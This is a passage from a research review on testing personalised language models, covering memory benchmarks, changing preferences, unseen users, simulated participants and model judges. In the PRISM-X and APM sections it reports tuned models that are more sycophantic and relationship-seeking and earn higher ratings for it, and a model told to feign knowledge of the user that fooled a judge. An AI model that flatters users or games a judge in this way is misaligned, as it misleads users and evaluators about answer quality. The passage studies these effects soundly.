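CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, above every larger model in the test. This seems to conflict with HorizonBench, where memory brought no benefit, but the systems and tasks differ. Mem0 has no comparable step for tracing what a new event affects, and the HorizonBench note-takers had only a general instruction to record changes. It is also common sense that a broken leg rules out cycling, whereas the fire in HorizonBench does not logically require a more joyful tone. CUPMem gained least on the unprompted requests, which are the most similar to HorizonBench's questions. It scored 32% and 43% on them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better without any memory system.

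Part of CUPMem's gain could also come from discarding too much, which STALE cannot detect because every scenario contains a real change.

### Real dialogues and tasks with tools

*AlpsBench*, published in July 2026, starts from real conversations, and models score much higher on it. In its updating task, a model receives the stored memories and a new dialogue, and must return the corrected memories. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, which penalises both missing and wrong memories, at 0.78. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were within 0.03 of that score.

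The paper describes these figures as a performance ceiling for current models. The ceiling may partly come from the task itself, because agreement between two human annotators was only 0.84. The score also combines memories that should change with ones that should stay the same and ones that are new, so it doesn't isolate changed preferences. The original conversations are real, but GPT-5.2 wrote the new dialogues that contain the updates, and people then checked them. GPT-5.2's narrow lead could be a result of its having written those dialogues.

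Like HorizonBench, *AlpsBench* found that simple search performs poorly. When the right memory was hidden among 1,000 others, word matching found it 21% of the time and a small meaning-based encoder found it 49% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which read the candidates themselves, found it more than 94% of the time. None of the memories were outdated, so simple search has trouble even when preferences haven't changed.

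Models also had trouble recording preferences that users only implied, and a system cannot update a preference it never recorded. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55% of the directly stated memories but 0.3% of the indirect ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 recovered 54% and 47%. The memory systems tested recorded more, but much of it was wrong. EverMemOS captured 93% of what it should have, but only 5% of what it stored was correct.

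A wrong memory can look like a change in the user. One part of *AlpsBench* tests whether an assistant keeps role-play separate from real life. For example, a middle-aged user's CV should leave out student years that the user only role-played. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 26% of the time without a memory system and less often with each memory system tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 84% of the time without a memory system.

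The PersonaMem benchmarks simulate users whose preferences can change over many sessions. Li and colleagues report that the second version found lower accuracy on changing preferences than on stable ones, which is consistent with the gap in their own results. *UserToolBench* (August 2026) took ten profiles with changed preferences from the first version of PersonaMem and asked models to complete tasks by calling software tools, following the latest preference. GLM-5 got every step right in 48.6% of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 37.9% and GPT-5.4 in 30.1%. Tasks that needed several tools were much harder, and GPT-5.4 completed only 11.8% of them. The paper calls this part preliminary. With ten profiles and no matching tasks for unchanged preferences, it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the changes.

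Retrieval can become less useful as history accumulates. In *HyperTrace*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to predict which reply simulated users from the second PersonaMem would choose. When they gave GPT-5 the five most similar past interactions, its accuracy was 8.5 points lower after 20 interactions than at the start. Their own method, which keeps five competing descriptions of what the user wants and gives more weight to those that predict the user's choices, gained 15.5 points and reached 37.7%. On real PRISM conversations, however, retrieval improved with more history.

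*PersonaMem-v3*, also from August, covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and counts reliance on an expired or contradicted preference as an outright failure. In its tests, memory systems reduced excessive personalisation in some models and increased it in others. Systems that repeatedly compressed a long history into notes tended to lose information from the middle of that history. The note-taking systems tested on HorizonBench similarly lost information they needed.

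Li and colleagues describe two further benchmarks from 2026 that cover other kinds of change. PERMA follows preferences that emerge or become more detailed as a user works through tasks. Memora adds, revises and deletes information over weeks or months, and penalises answers that rely on obsolete details.

### Whether recent evidence deserves more weight

Results conflict most sharply on HorizonBench. In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested their memory system, CAPTURE, and several others on it without training them on its data. Their "belief revision accuracy" was 72% with the full history, 79% when the system favoured recent evidence and 78% for CAPTURE. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, using the most recent turns lowered accuracy for every model, and the best of the 25 models reached only 52.8% on the full benchmark.

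The two sets of figures probably measure different things. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, scored 15.9% on the part of HorizonBench that Li and colleagues gave it. Hossain and colleagues built their systems on open models of about the same size, yet their system scored 42% even without information about the user, far above the 20% expected from guessing among five replies. Their results are therefore useful for comparing memory systems, but they don't show that HorizonBench is easier than Li and colleagues found.

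On a second measure, CAPTURE resolved 72% of contradictions correctly, while the system that favoured recent evidence resolved 58%. Results from Hossain and colleagues' own simulated users suggest why the ranking changed. The table shows how often each system followed a real change, how often it stored a false one because of noise such as sarcasm or typing errors, and how long it took to adapt on average.

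| System | Followed real changes | False updates from noise | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 73.4% | 31.5% | 4.9 |
| Recent evidence first | 85.7% | 41.2% | 2.8 |
| New claims replace old ones | 81.5% | 24.1% | 4.0 |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 3.4 |

Favouring recent evidence worked best for users whose preferences had changed and worst for those who had only been joking. CAPTURE stores lasting preferences, context-specific preferences and passing wishes in separate layers, and can ask the user when the evidence is unclear. It was a little slower but made far fewer false updates. When a user wanted different things in different settings, CAPTURE correctly limited the new preference to its setting 71% of the time, compared with 4% for the system in which new claims replace old ones.

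Unlike most of its competitors, CAPTURE had trained on other users from the same generator. A simpler system trained on the same labels followed 82.1% of real changes and had a false-update rate of 12.4%, so most of CAPTURE's advantage came from learning what real changes look like in that data. CAPTURE had a smaller advantage with 40 real people, who used an assistant for two to three weeks and later rated sample replies without knowing which system had produced them. They gave CAPTURE an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the system that replaces old claims. Lasting preferences have little time to change in two or three weeks, so the ratings probably reflect mainly how each system handled temporary and context-specific wishes.

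## Whether simulated users and model judges can stand in for people

Nearly all the users whose preferences changed in these tests were simulated, and some of the clearest gains for new users came from tests on PersonalLLM's mixture-made users, who are also simulated. Researchers use simulated users because a person's recorded choices cover only the responses that existed at the time. Each new model writes new responses, and the people in the data set are no longer available to compare them. A simulated user is always available, and a model judge, a language model that rates responses in place of a person, can score thousands of responses.

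To find out what is lost when simulated users and model judges replace people, a researcher has to run the same experiment with people and with their substitutes. Kirk and colleagues did this in PRISM-X, published in May 2026.

### Four models and the people they were tuned for

The 530 PRISM participants who returned after two years compared four models without knowing which was which. The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B. The pooled model was the same Llama after further training on all PRISM participants' preferences. The individually tuned model was trained on the same preferences with P-DPO, which adds a vector for each person. The personalised prompting model was an ordinary Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a description of the participant in its prompt.

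Each participant completed four rounds, one each on a subject of their choice, their values, a controversy and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed one prompt, saw replies from four models side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

| Model | Favourite first reply | Rating compared with generic | The same at equal length |
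|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 | +3.26 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +2.54 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Personalised prompting | 17.7% | −3.61 | −1.96 |

Training on everybody's pooled preferences produced three quarters of the 5.78-point gain, and individual tuning added only 1.46 points. In the rankings, the individually tuned model beat the generic model 59% of the time but beat the pooled model only 51% of the time (95% interval 49% to 53%).

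Personalised prompting did worse than no personalisation. Its average rating was 59, close to the generic model's, when the prompt summarised the person's preferences. The average was 52 when the prompt listed only demographic details, but the rankings showed no clear difference between the two kinds of prompt. Kirk and colleagues note that they used small models and did not optimise the prompts, so prompting probably works better in the largest commercial systems.

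All the participants were seen users, so the study provides evidence about ageing profiles but not about new users. It also does not establish why the personal part added so little. The old choices may have gone out of date, although most participants said that their written wishes still held, or there may have been too few choices per person. A third possibility, suggested by Kirk and colleagues, is that the pooled model may adapt to people without knowing who they are, because a prompt already reveals something about what its author wants. Training some vectors on fresh choices would have tested the first explanation. Giving some participants another person's vector would have shown how much the right one mattered.

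### Longer and more flattering answers

The tuned models also wrote longer first replies, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for personalised prompting. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a reply being chosen. At equal length, the pooled model was no more likely than the generic one to write the favourite first reply. Short replies also explained much of the prompted model's poor results.

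Kirk and colleagues note that the individually tuned model kept a lead over the generic one at equal length, and take this as a sign that individual tuning does more than lengthen answers. The comparison with the pooled model gives weaker support. At equal length, both tuned models had 1.19 times the generic model's odds of ranking first, and the difference between their ratings halved to 0.72 points, about one standard error. However, adjusting for length may remove a real benefit of tuning if some participants want fuller answers.

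Flattery is a more serious confound. A model judge, GPT-5.4, scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend) and 0.46 higher for specificity. At equal length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. The increase was 1.11 points for relationship-seeking and 4.88 for specificity.

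Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a rough breakdown of the tuned models' lead over the other two, which averaged about 6.9 rating points. If the associations are causal, specificity accounts for 2.2 of those points, length for 1.9, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. The last two qualities would then make up about a quarter of the lead, and people may value them less over time. In the four-week trial of warm and cold assistants, for example, the appeal of a warm manner faded, a change that can't be seen in ratings given after a few minutes.

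### The same experiment with simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details, values and written wishes about AI. In one version, GPT-4o read and ranked the participant's four conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models on the same theme, then ranked them.

They compared the overall results using an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula that estimates each model's probability of ranking first. For the human participants, these probabilities were 31% for the individually tuned model, 30% for the pooled one, 22% for the generic one and 17% for personalised prompting. The simulated probabilities correlated with the human ones at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the human conversations and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations.

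A high correlation is easy to get with only four models. Swapping the first two human figures gives a list that still correlates at 0.99 with the original. GPT-4o made a similar swap when it read the human conversations. It correctly found that tuning beat prompting, but it ranked the pooled model above the individually tuned one, reversing the only comparison that isolates individual tuning. The difference between the two human figures was small enough that the reversal could be chance, and the correlation does not show whether it was. Other settings may not show even this much agreement on averages. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites a comparison of 45 models in which the strong ones did not reliably simulate groups of people.

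To measure agreement on individual choices, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. Suppose a person ranks four models A, B, C, D and the simulator ranks them B, A, D, C. Four models form six pairs. The two rankings agree on A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D, and disagree on A–B and C–D, so

tau = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random ones. A tau of 0.33 means that two rankings put two thirds of the pairs in the same order.

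| Ranking compared with the person's own | Tau | Pairs in agreement | Favourite identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's ratings, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 78.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The same ranking for everybody | about 0.18 | 59% | about 31% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 55.5% | 32.3% |
| Random | 0 | 50% | 25% |

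The top row somewhat overstates people's consistency, because they gave their ratings and rankings in the same sitting. But even the 68% agreement after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to a tau of 0.36, well above that of either simulator.

The middle row is a non-personalised baseline for the simulators, calculated from the human win rates by predicting the population's overall ranking for every participant. GPT-4o did worse than this baseline after its own conversations, even though it had a profile of each participant. It did slightly better than the baseline after reading the human conversations, but this may be because some of those conversations went better than others, which anyone could see without knowing the participant. Repeating the test with another person's profile would show whether the profile helped.

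A simulator can get the average right even when its prediction for every individual is wrong. Suppose Ines prefers short answers and Tom prefers long ones, but the simulator predicts the reverse. It will still correctly show that the two users are evenly divided, and a company choosing one model for everybody could rely on that result. But a test of personalisation needs accurate predictions for each user, because it measures whether Ines gets the answer that suits her.

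Part of GPT-4o's error came from the order in which it saw the models. After its own conversations, it ranked the model in first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in last position best 7.2% of the time, while people did so 24.1% and 28.6% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias largely cancels in the averages, but it still adds errors to individual rankings. A developer can reduce the bias by asking for each judgement several times with the models in different orders.

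### Simulated people are easier to serve

The simulated participants also talked differently from the human ones. On a scale of 1 to 10 for naturalness, GPT-5.4 gave the human messages 7.3 and the simulated ones 2.3. The simulated participants agreed with and praised the assistant more, disclosed more about themselves and repeated details from their profiles. They favoured standard debate topics such as universal basic income, and only the human participants brought up subjects such as abortion and recent news.

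A simulated user that recites its profile states the preferences that a personalised model is supposed to infer. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model extract facts and preferences about users from real and synthetic conversations, and human annotators checked them. Extraction was harder from real conversations, where the share of doubtful or wrong entries was 22 percentage points higher. The most common mistake was to generalise from too little, for example by recording that someone was learning French after a single request for a translation.

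Similar differences appear outside personalisation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators work with AI agents on the same benchmark. The simulators gave more positive feedback than people did, and were so cooperative that agents succeeded more often with them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulators behaved very differently from real users in coding and writing. Combining simulators with different strengths narrowed the gap somewhat.

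GPT-4o with a written profile is a simple simulator, and newer ones may do better. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a model to work out a person's state, such as their stance and emotions, before it writes as that person. In its study with participants, 76.6% found the replies at least quite natural, compared with 72.1% for a model without this training. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulator an evaluator's own explanations and a record of how that person used the interface. This second approach is closer to what a test of personalisation needs, because a reply can sound natural and still express someone else's preference.

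### When judges reward the look of personalisation

Zhang and colleagues also tested model judges. Five language models each answered prompts with and without relevant facts about a user. Three annotators and the same five models then compared the two versions on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference and higher scores favour the personalised answer. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. Their average score was 3.18, while the models' averages ranged from 3.41 to 4.02.

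A judge that scores answers too high on average can still be useful for comparing them. Llama 3.3 70B gave the highest scores of all, but its ratings also had the highest correlation with the human average, at 0.38. The three annotators' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.33, which implies that a fourth annotator's ratings would correlate with the average of the three at roughly 0.44. The best model judge was therefore not far behind another human outsider. The worst, Gemma 4 31B, had a correlation of only 0.11.

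The annotators were outsiders who knew a few facts about each user and had to imagine what that user would like. The study shows that model judges overrate personalised answers compared with human outsiders, but the users themselves might disagree with both. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) avoids this problem by asking people about research reports that a system had personalised for them. Four model judges were given the same material as each user, plus six examples, and had to predict what the user had liked. They did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

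One cause of the inflated scores is that some judges score an answer higher for mentioning the user. An answer that opens by referring to the reader's interest in machine learning looks personalised even if the rest is generic. The annotators were indifferent to such mentions, while several open models scored answers higher for them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored answers lower. Models that mentioned user facts more often in their own answers also tended to favour such mentions more as judges, although five models provide only weak evidence of this. A developer who uses one model both to write and to judge answers could therefore mistake its habit of mentioning the user for good personalisation.

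Checking one model judge against another may not reveal where both differ from people. Zhang and colleagues asked models and human annotators which facts about a user were relevant to a prompt. The models marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, while the annotators marked about 20%. Agreement was 0.60 among the models but only 0.30 between the models and the annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

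### Making a judge's bias cancel out

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, show that a judge is easily fooled. They told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge that also had no information about the user raised the model's personalisation score from 1.9 to 8.9 out of 10.

Their remedy is to assign preferences at random. Each simulated user has a way of writing, such as enthusiastic or anxious, and a hidden table links it to a preference about responses. In one run, enthusiastic users may like persuasive answers, and in another they may dislike them. The judge never rates personalisation as such. It scores how strongly an answer shows each of ten styles, and the benchmark calculates

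score for user u = p_1 J_1 + p_2 J_2 + … + p_10 J_10

where J_1 is the judge's score for the first style and p_1 is the user's preference for it, which is positive, negative or zero. Suppose the judge rates every answer three points too high for persuasiveness. This adds to the score when the user likes persuasive answers and subtracts the same amount when the user dislikes them. The two cases are equally likely, so an answer written without knowledge of the user scores zero on average, whatever the judge's bias. In a version of this calculation with a neutral score of 5.5, the model that pretended to know the user scored 5.4.

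APM is also a new-user test, because its 1,000 test users are separate from its 4,000 training users. The best method in the main comparison predicts a person's preferred style from how they write and adds a matching instruction to the prompt. With two past prompts per user, it beat the non-personalised answer in 64% of comparisons, excluding ties, while a version given the true preference won 74%. With only 500 training users, the method won 55%, which fits the argument that training on more people improves results for new users.

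The guarantee of a zero average applies only to answers written without knowledge of the user. If the judge can't tell persuasive answers from unpersuasive ones, it will give too little credit to a model that has learned the preference. The random table removes real regularities along with stereotypes. People who write tersely may well like terse answers, and an assistant that used this would serve them well. APM therefore measures whether a model can learn an arbitrary link between people and preferences, not how much real users would benefit. Users in the benchmark don't change, but a developer could add this by switching a user's way of writing halfway through the history, which would also change the hidden preference.

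Judges are also more reliable when they are given the right answer. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged responses against a record of what the user really wanted, and its severity scores agreed closely with human annotators' scores (0.87 on a similar scale). Testers can easily keep such a record for a simulated user but rarely have one for a real user.

### Questions that simulation can settle

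The strongest argument for simulated users is that the developer knows what they prefer and when their preferences changed. A developer can also rerun a simulated history with one sentence added, as Li and colleagues did with HorizonBench, which is impossible with a real person's life.

Simulated users can also improve on tests that have no user. Besides comparing real accounts with blank sessions, Wang and colleagues simulated users by giving the model a random conversation history, a relevant history or a written profile. Recommendations varied at least as much with profiles as with real accounts, and far less in blank sessions. Simulated users can match the amount of variety without matching what particular people would see, so Wang and colleagues recommend calibrating them against data from real users.

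Simulation can show whether a method can learn a clear preference and, if it can't, which step fails. Failures are more informative than successes, because a method that loses track of a simulated user who never contradicts herself is unlikely to follow a person who does. A method that succeeds may only have learned how simulated users talk. Simulation can also rank models whose average scores differ a lot, provided that a study with people has confirmed a similar ranking.

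Simulation cannot show how often people's preferences change, how satisfied they are, or whether an advantage as small as 1.46 points is real. A developer also cannot make up for a small human study by adding simulated participants. If simulated choices correlate with people's own at ρ, adding any number of them reduces the variance of an estimate from human data by at most a share ρ². For two evenly matched models, ρ roughly equals tau. GPT-4o's tau is 0.11, so adding unlimited simulated participants to 530 real ones gives the precision of about 536 real people. A simulator as consistent with people as they are with themselves, with a tau of 0.57, would raise that to about 785.

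## Why few benchmarks test either, and what testing both would take

A benchmark's data determine whether it can test new users or changed preferences with real people. The table below shows what ten benchmarks for personalised language models offer. LaMP uses people's past writing, ratings and labels. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) does the same for longer texts such as emails and product reviews. PrefEval checks whether a model follows a preference that appeared earlier in a long conversation. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, in which 100 simulated users reveal their tastes over long histories.

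| Benchmark | Holds out users | Preferences change | Change recorded | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP | In one of its two splits | Possibly | No, only dates | Yes |
| LongLaMP | In one of its two settings | Possibly | No, only dates | Yes |
| PRISM | In splits that later papers added | Only in the two-year follow-up | As edits to written wishes | Yes |
| PersonalLLM | Yes | No | – | No |
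| PrefEval | Not applicable | No | – | No |
| PersonaMem | Not applicable | Yes | In dated profiles | No |
| RealPref | Not applicable | No | – | No |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Apparently | No | – | Real histories, generated responses |
| AlpsBench | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Real dialogues, generated updates |
| HorizonBench | Not applicable | Yes | Yes, with the cause | No |

"Not applicable" marks benchmarks that test ready-made models, which read a person's history in the prompt and have not been trained on data from the benchmark's users. The entries on change for PrefEval and PersonaMem are based on Li and colleagues' comparison of the two with HorizonBench.

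Five of the ten benchmarks hold out users, counting splits made in later papers, and four contain a recorded change. PRISM is in both groups and comes closest to a joint test. But everyone in its two-year follow-up was a seen user, so nobody has yet tested a model on a new user whose preferences had changed. The ten are well-known benchmarks, not a random sample, so they don't show how common each test is. Outside the ten, for example, STALE also tests changes and APM also holds out users, but both rely on simulated people.

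RealPref tests whether models can generalise preferences to "unseen scenarios", but these are new situations for the same user, so it doesn't test new users. Each simulated user has ten preferences that come up in conversation and three more that follow from them. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. Models did worse on these inferred preferences. RealPref also records the event that led to each preference, so its generator already has some of what it would need to replace one preference with another.

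*Personalized RewardBench* has 2,830 test questions, each from a different person. It lists separate numbers of people for training, validation and testing, which implies a user split. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the person's criteria and another that deliberately ignored them. In the main comparison, the reward models were given no profile, yet the best one chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time. Some criteria probably match what most people want. Human raters also gave the rejected responses lower marks for helpfulness, between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 or more for the chosen ones. Because each person has only one question, the benchmark can't show whether a model serves a person consistently, before or after their preferences change.

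### How LaMP's two splits became one

LaMP could have become a standard test for new users, because it offers a user split as well as a time split, but several later papers report only the time split. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani, 2024) uses it to study how much recent records matter. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (Wang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) also base their main results on it.

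Salemi and colleagues argue that training parameters for each user works badly for people with little history, and Wang, Mou and colleagues expect that grouping similar users will help such people. The time split can't test either claim, because the people in its test set also have earlier data in the training set.

A time split doesn't identify preference shifts either. LongLaMP's temporal setting puts each person's latest text in the test set, the one before it in the validation set and the third-latest in the training set. Kumar and colleagues intend this to capture changes in style, but they don't measure whether anyone's style changed. The data for one of the four tasks, writing Reddit posts, has no dates, so they split it at random.

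Other researchers have kept LaMP's test users out of training, including Sui and colleagues in their study of shared adapters. Hao, Tan and colleagues (2025) report results on both splits in *Reflective Personalization Optimization*. In their method, one model writes a general answer and a second rewrites it to suit the user. For the user split, they trained on 100 people and tested on 50 others. The method tagged films more accurately than a model without any user information, by 14.1 percentage points on both splits. Accuracy rose from 21.4% to 35.5% on the user split and from 43.0% to 57.1% on the time split. The method's lower score on the user split therefore reflects harder questions rather than a failure on new users.

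These figures should be treated with some caution. On product ratings, each of the six methods compared had an average error exactly 0.011 higher on the user split. Separate tests on different people would rarely produce the same difference for every method.

### What LongLaMP found for new users and later texts

LongLaMP gives a better view of the two settings because it includes one model that trained on neither group of people and another that trained on the benchmark's own users. LLaMA-2, with seven billion parameters, did the tasks without further training. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the much smaller FLAN-T5 separately for each setting. Both models wrote each text with and without some of the person's earlier texts in the prompt. FLAN-T5 received one earlier text, and LLaMA-2 received between one and four. The table gives ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with what the person wrote,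 first without the earlier texts and then with them.

| Task | LLaMA-2, new users | LLaMA-2, later texts | FLAN-T5, new users | FLAN-T5, later texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.111 → 0.299 | 0.116 → 0.256 | 0.138 → 0.226 | 0.194 → 0.362 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.192 → 0.219 | 0.189 → 0.200 | 0.244 → 0.244 | 0.229 → 0.238 |
| Product reviews | 0.135 → 0.137 | 0.140 → 0.136 | 0.134 → 0.138 | 0.137 → 0.144 |
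| Reddit posts (random split) | 0.111 → 0.126 | 0.111 → 0.123 | 0.120 → 0.122 | 0.120 → 0.127 |

On all four tasks, LLaMA-2 gained more from the earlier texts in the new-user setting than in the setting with known users. Kumar and colleagues did not train it on either group, so the people or texts in the new-user setting must have been easier to personalise for. FLAN-T5 showed the opposite pattern on all four tasks with the same test texts, which suggests that it benefited from having trained on the people it was tested on.

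This is clearest in the emails. Without earlier text in the prompt, FLAN-T5 scored 0.194 for known people and 0.138 for new ones, while LLaMA-2 scored about the same for both. FLAN-T5 may have learned people's sign-offs or recurring subjects during training. Adding an earlier email raised its score by 0.168 for known people and 0.088 for new ones. A developer who ran only the temporal setting would therefore have expected nearly twice the gain that new users got.

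The evidence is limited because each result comes from a single run. The pattern held on three of four tasks when FLAN-T5's prompt included two earlier texts instead of one.

### Whether a model that only reads a profile needs a user split

A ready-made model that is given a profile in its prompt has no training users, so dividing people into seen and unseen is pointless as long as nobody has adjusted any part of the system using the test users' data. In the table above, everyone was a new user for LLaMA-2 in both settings.

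Many systems that use prompts have trained parts. Salemi and colleagues left their language model unchanged but trained the retriever, which picks the past records that go into the prompt. In one version, the retriever picks a record, the language model answers with that record in its prompt, and the answer is scored against what the person wrote. The retriever is rewarded if its pick led to a better answer than the untrained retriever's pick. Its weights are the same for everybody, but they were trained on earlier questions by the people in the test. Liu and colleagues similarly trained a small network to choose records and decide when to stop adding them.

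A shared retriever probably can't memorise much about thousands of people, so the advantage for users seen in training may be small. Measuring that advantage requires splitting the data by user. The test should compare how much training improves results for seen and unseen users, since one group may be harder than the other even before training.

Developers can also tune a system on the test users without any training. For example, they can choose the number of retrieved records that works best for those users, or rewrite a memory system's instructions after reading the users' failed conversations. LongLaMP's new-user setting provides a separate group of people for such choices.

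*Personalized RewardBench* shows why these trained parts matter. Reward models chose less accurately with a person's raw history in the prompt than with no history. The researchers then used the training portion of the source data set to train a separate model to turn a history into a list of what the person probably wants. With that list, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the result without a history. The system had to learn from other people how to read a history well, so it needed testing on new people.

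A user split also can't rule out that the language model was originally trained on a test user's public writing. Kumar and colleagues included a private email collection partly for this reason. Texts written after the model's training ended would serve the same purpose.

### Why suitable data are scarce

Most data sets hold too little about each person. In the LoRe tests on PRISM, a typical participant had about four preference pairs for fitting and four for scoring. A joint test has to divide these pairs again, because it needs several for each preference from both before and after a possible change. Histories of people's writing are longer, with about 35 reviews per person and 120 abstracts per researcher in LongLaMP, but a review shows how a person writes rather than which of two answers they would prefer to read.

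Many preference records don't identify who made each choice. The usual test for a reward model consists of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, as *Personalized RewardBench* notes. Without an identifier, a developer can't keep one person's choices out of training. The developer also can't tell whether two conflicting choices came from one person whose taste changed or from two people who disagree.

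Identifiers and long histories make data more sensitive. Salemi and colleagues avoided training the language model partly because it could memorise personal information. Privacy also restricts testing on existing benchmarks. Wang, Mou and colleagues left out LaMP's email task because its data are not public, and Kumar and colleagues did not run GPT-3.5 on their private emails. These omissions remove some of the most informative cases. In Salemi and colleagues' tests, the best personalised method raised ROUGE-1, another measure of overlap, by 0.098 on email subjects and by no more than 0.027 on the other writing tasks. Guo and colleagues mention privacy as an advantage of RealPref's invented users, and cost as an advantage of using a model as the judge instead of human raters.

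Following people over time also takes many participants and a lot of data. Only about a third of PRISM's original participants took part in its follow-up. In HorizonBench's panel, fewer than half of the 960 reports on planned events were usable, and the panel collected roughly 1,000 ratings for every event that appeared to change someone's preferences.

Even a long history with names and dates doesn't show when a preference changed, which is why Li and colleagues scripted the changes in HorizonBench. With real people, researchers have to ask about preferences at intervals, and they can't do this for past conversations.

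The way benchmarks report scores also gives developers little reason to collect such data. Suppose 10% of test questions concern a changed preference, and a model's accuracy is 40% on those questions and 60% on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 58%, and raising its accuracy on the changed-preference questions to 60% would add only two points.

In Liu and colleagues' results, an average hid harm in this way. When they increased the retrieved records in the prompt from five to ten, their overall quality index fell by only 0.8 points from 98.7. But the share of inputs for which the profile made the result worse than no profile rose from 23.2% to 31.7%.

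### A joint test with real people

A joint test needs four groups of questions, covering changed and unchanged preferences for both seen and unseen users. The design proposed here would take about 15 weeks and measure ten preferences about answers, such as length, tone and the use of worked examples.

1. At the start, the researchers assign each participant at random to the seen or unseen group. Everyone makes 50 comparisons between two responses, five for each preference.
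2. A few days later, everyone makes 20 more comparisons on the same preferences. These measure ordinary inconsistency.
3. For 13 weeks, participants talk to an assistant for about ten minutes a week on subjects of their own choosing, and report any major events in their lives.
4. At the end of the 13 weeks, everyone makes 70 comparisons on new prompts. For each preference, five of these help decide whether it has changed, and two are for scoring the models.
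5. Two weeks later, participants make 20 more comparisons to confirm the apparent changes, along with some on preferences that seemed stable.

Only the seen group's first comparisons go into training. At test time, the model should get the same number of examples from each person in both groups. Otherwise, a performance gap between the groups could come from unequal amounts of data, as may have happened when PReF did much worse on unseen users.

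Researchers have to use separate comparisons to identify a change in preference and to score the models. If a participant with a stable preference for short answers happens to choose several long ones, the researchers may wrongly record a change. Scoring the models on those same choices would then count a model that still predicts short answers as failing to update.

Participants should all use the same non-personalised assistant during the 13 weeks, so that the models being tested don't influence their preferences. The researchers also need to record what evidence of each change appears in the conversations: a direct statement, a few choices, an event that implies it, or nothing. They should count changes that left no evidence separately.

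The same questions should go to several other systems for comparison:

- the non-personalised baseline, trained on the same seen users;
- the personalised model with its profile frozen at the start, which shows what updating adds;
- the personalised model with another participant's profile;
- the personalised model with a sentence stating the current preference, which shows how much of the loss comes from failing to infer the change.

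Giving the model another person's profile is an important control because any example can help a model with a task. When Liu and colleagues replaced a person's records with similar ones from other people, the profile still provided more than half of its original benefit, measured by the probability the model gave to the person's real text.

The main measure is accuracy on preference pairs, averaged over the people in each group. The invented results below show how to read it.

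| | Unchanged preferences | Changed preferences | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised model, seen users | 66% | 58% | 8 points |
| Personalised model, unseen users | 64% | 51% | 13 points |
| Non-personalised baseline | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

The baseline has no information about anyone's old preferences, so its two-point loss suggests that the questions about changed preferences were slightly harder. The personalised model loses six points more than the baseline for seen users and eleven points more for unseen ones. The five-point difference is the interaction, which is the extra loss a change in preferences causes when the user is new. Separate studies of new users and of changed preferences could not measure it. In this example, new users whose preferences had changed would have been better off with the baseline.

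### How many people the test needs

The number of questions depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two independent groups of equal size, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_1 × (1 − p_1) + p_2 × (1 − p_2)) / (p_1 − p_2)²

where p_1 and p_2 are the two accuracies. For 60% and 55%, n is about 1,500 questions per group.

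An interaction is the difference between two differences, so its estimate contains the random error of four groups instead of two. Detecting a five-point interaction takes about 3,000 questions per group, or 12,000 in total. Half of them have to concern changed preferences, and those questions are the hard ones to find.

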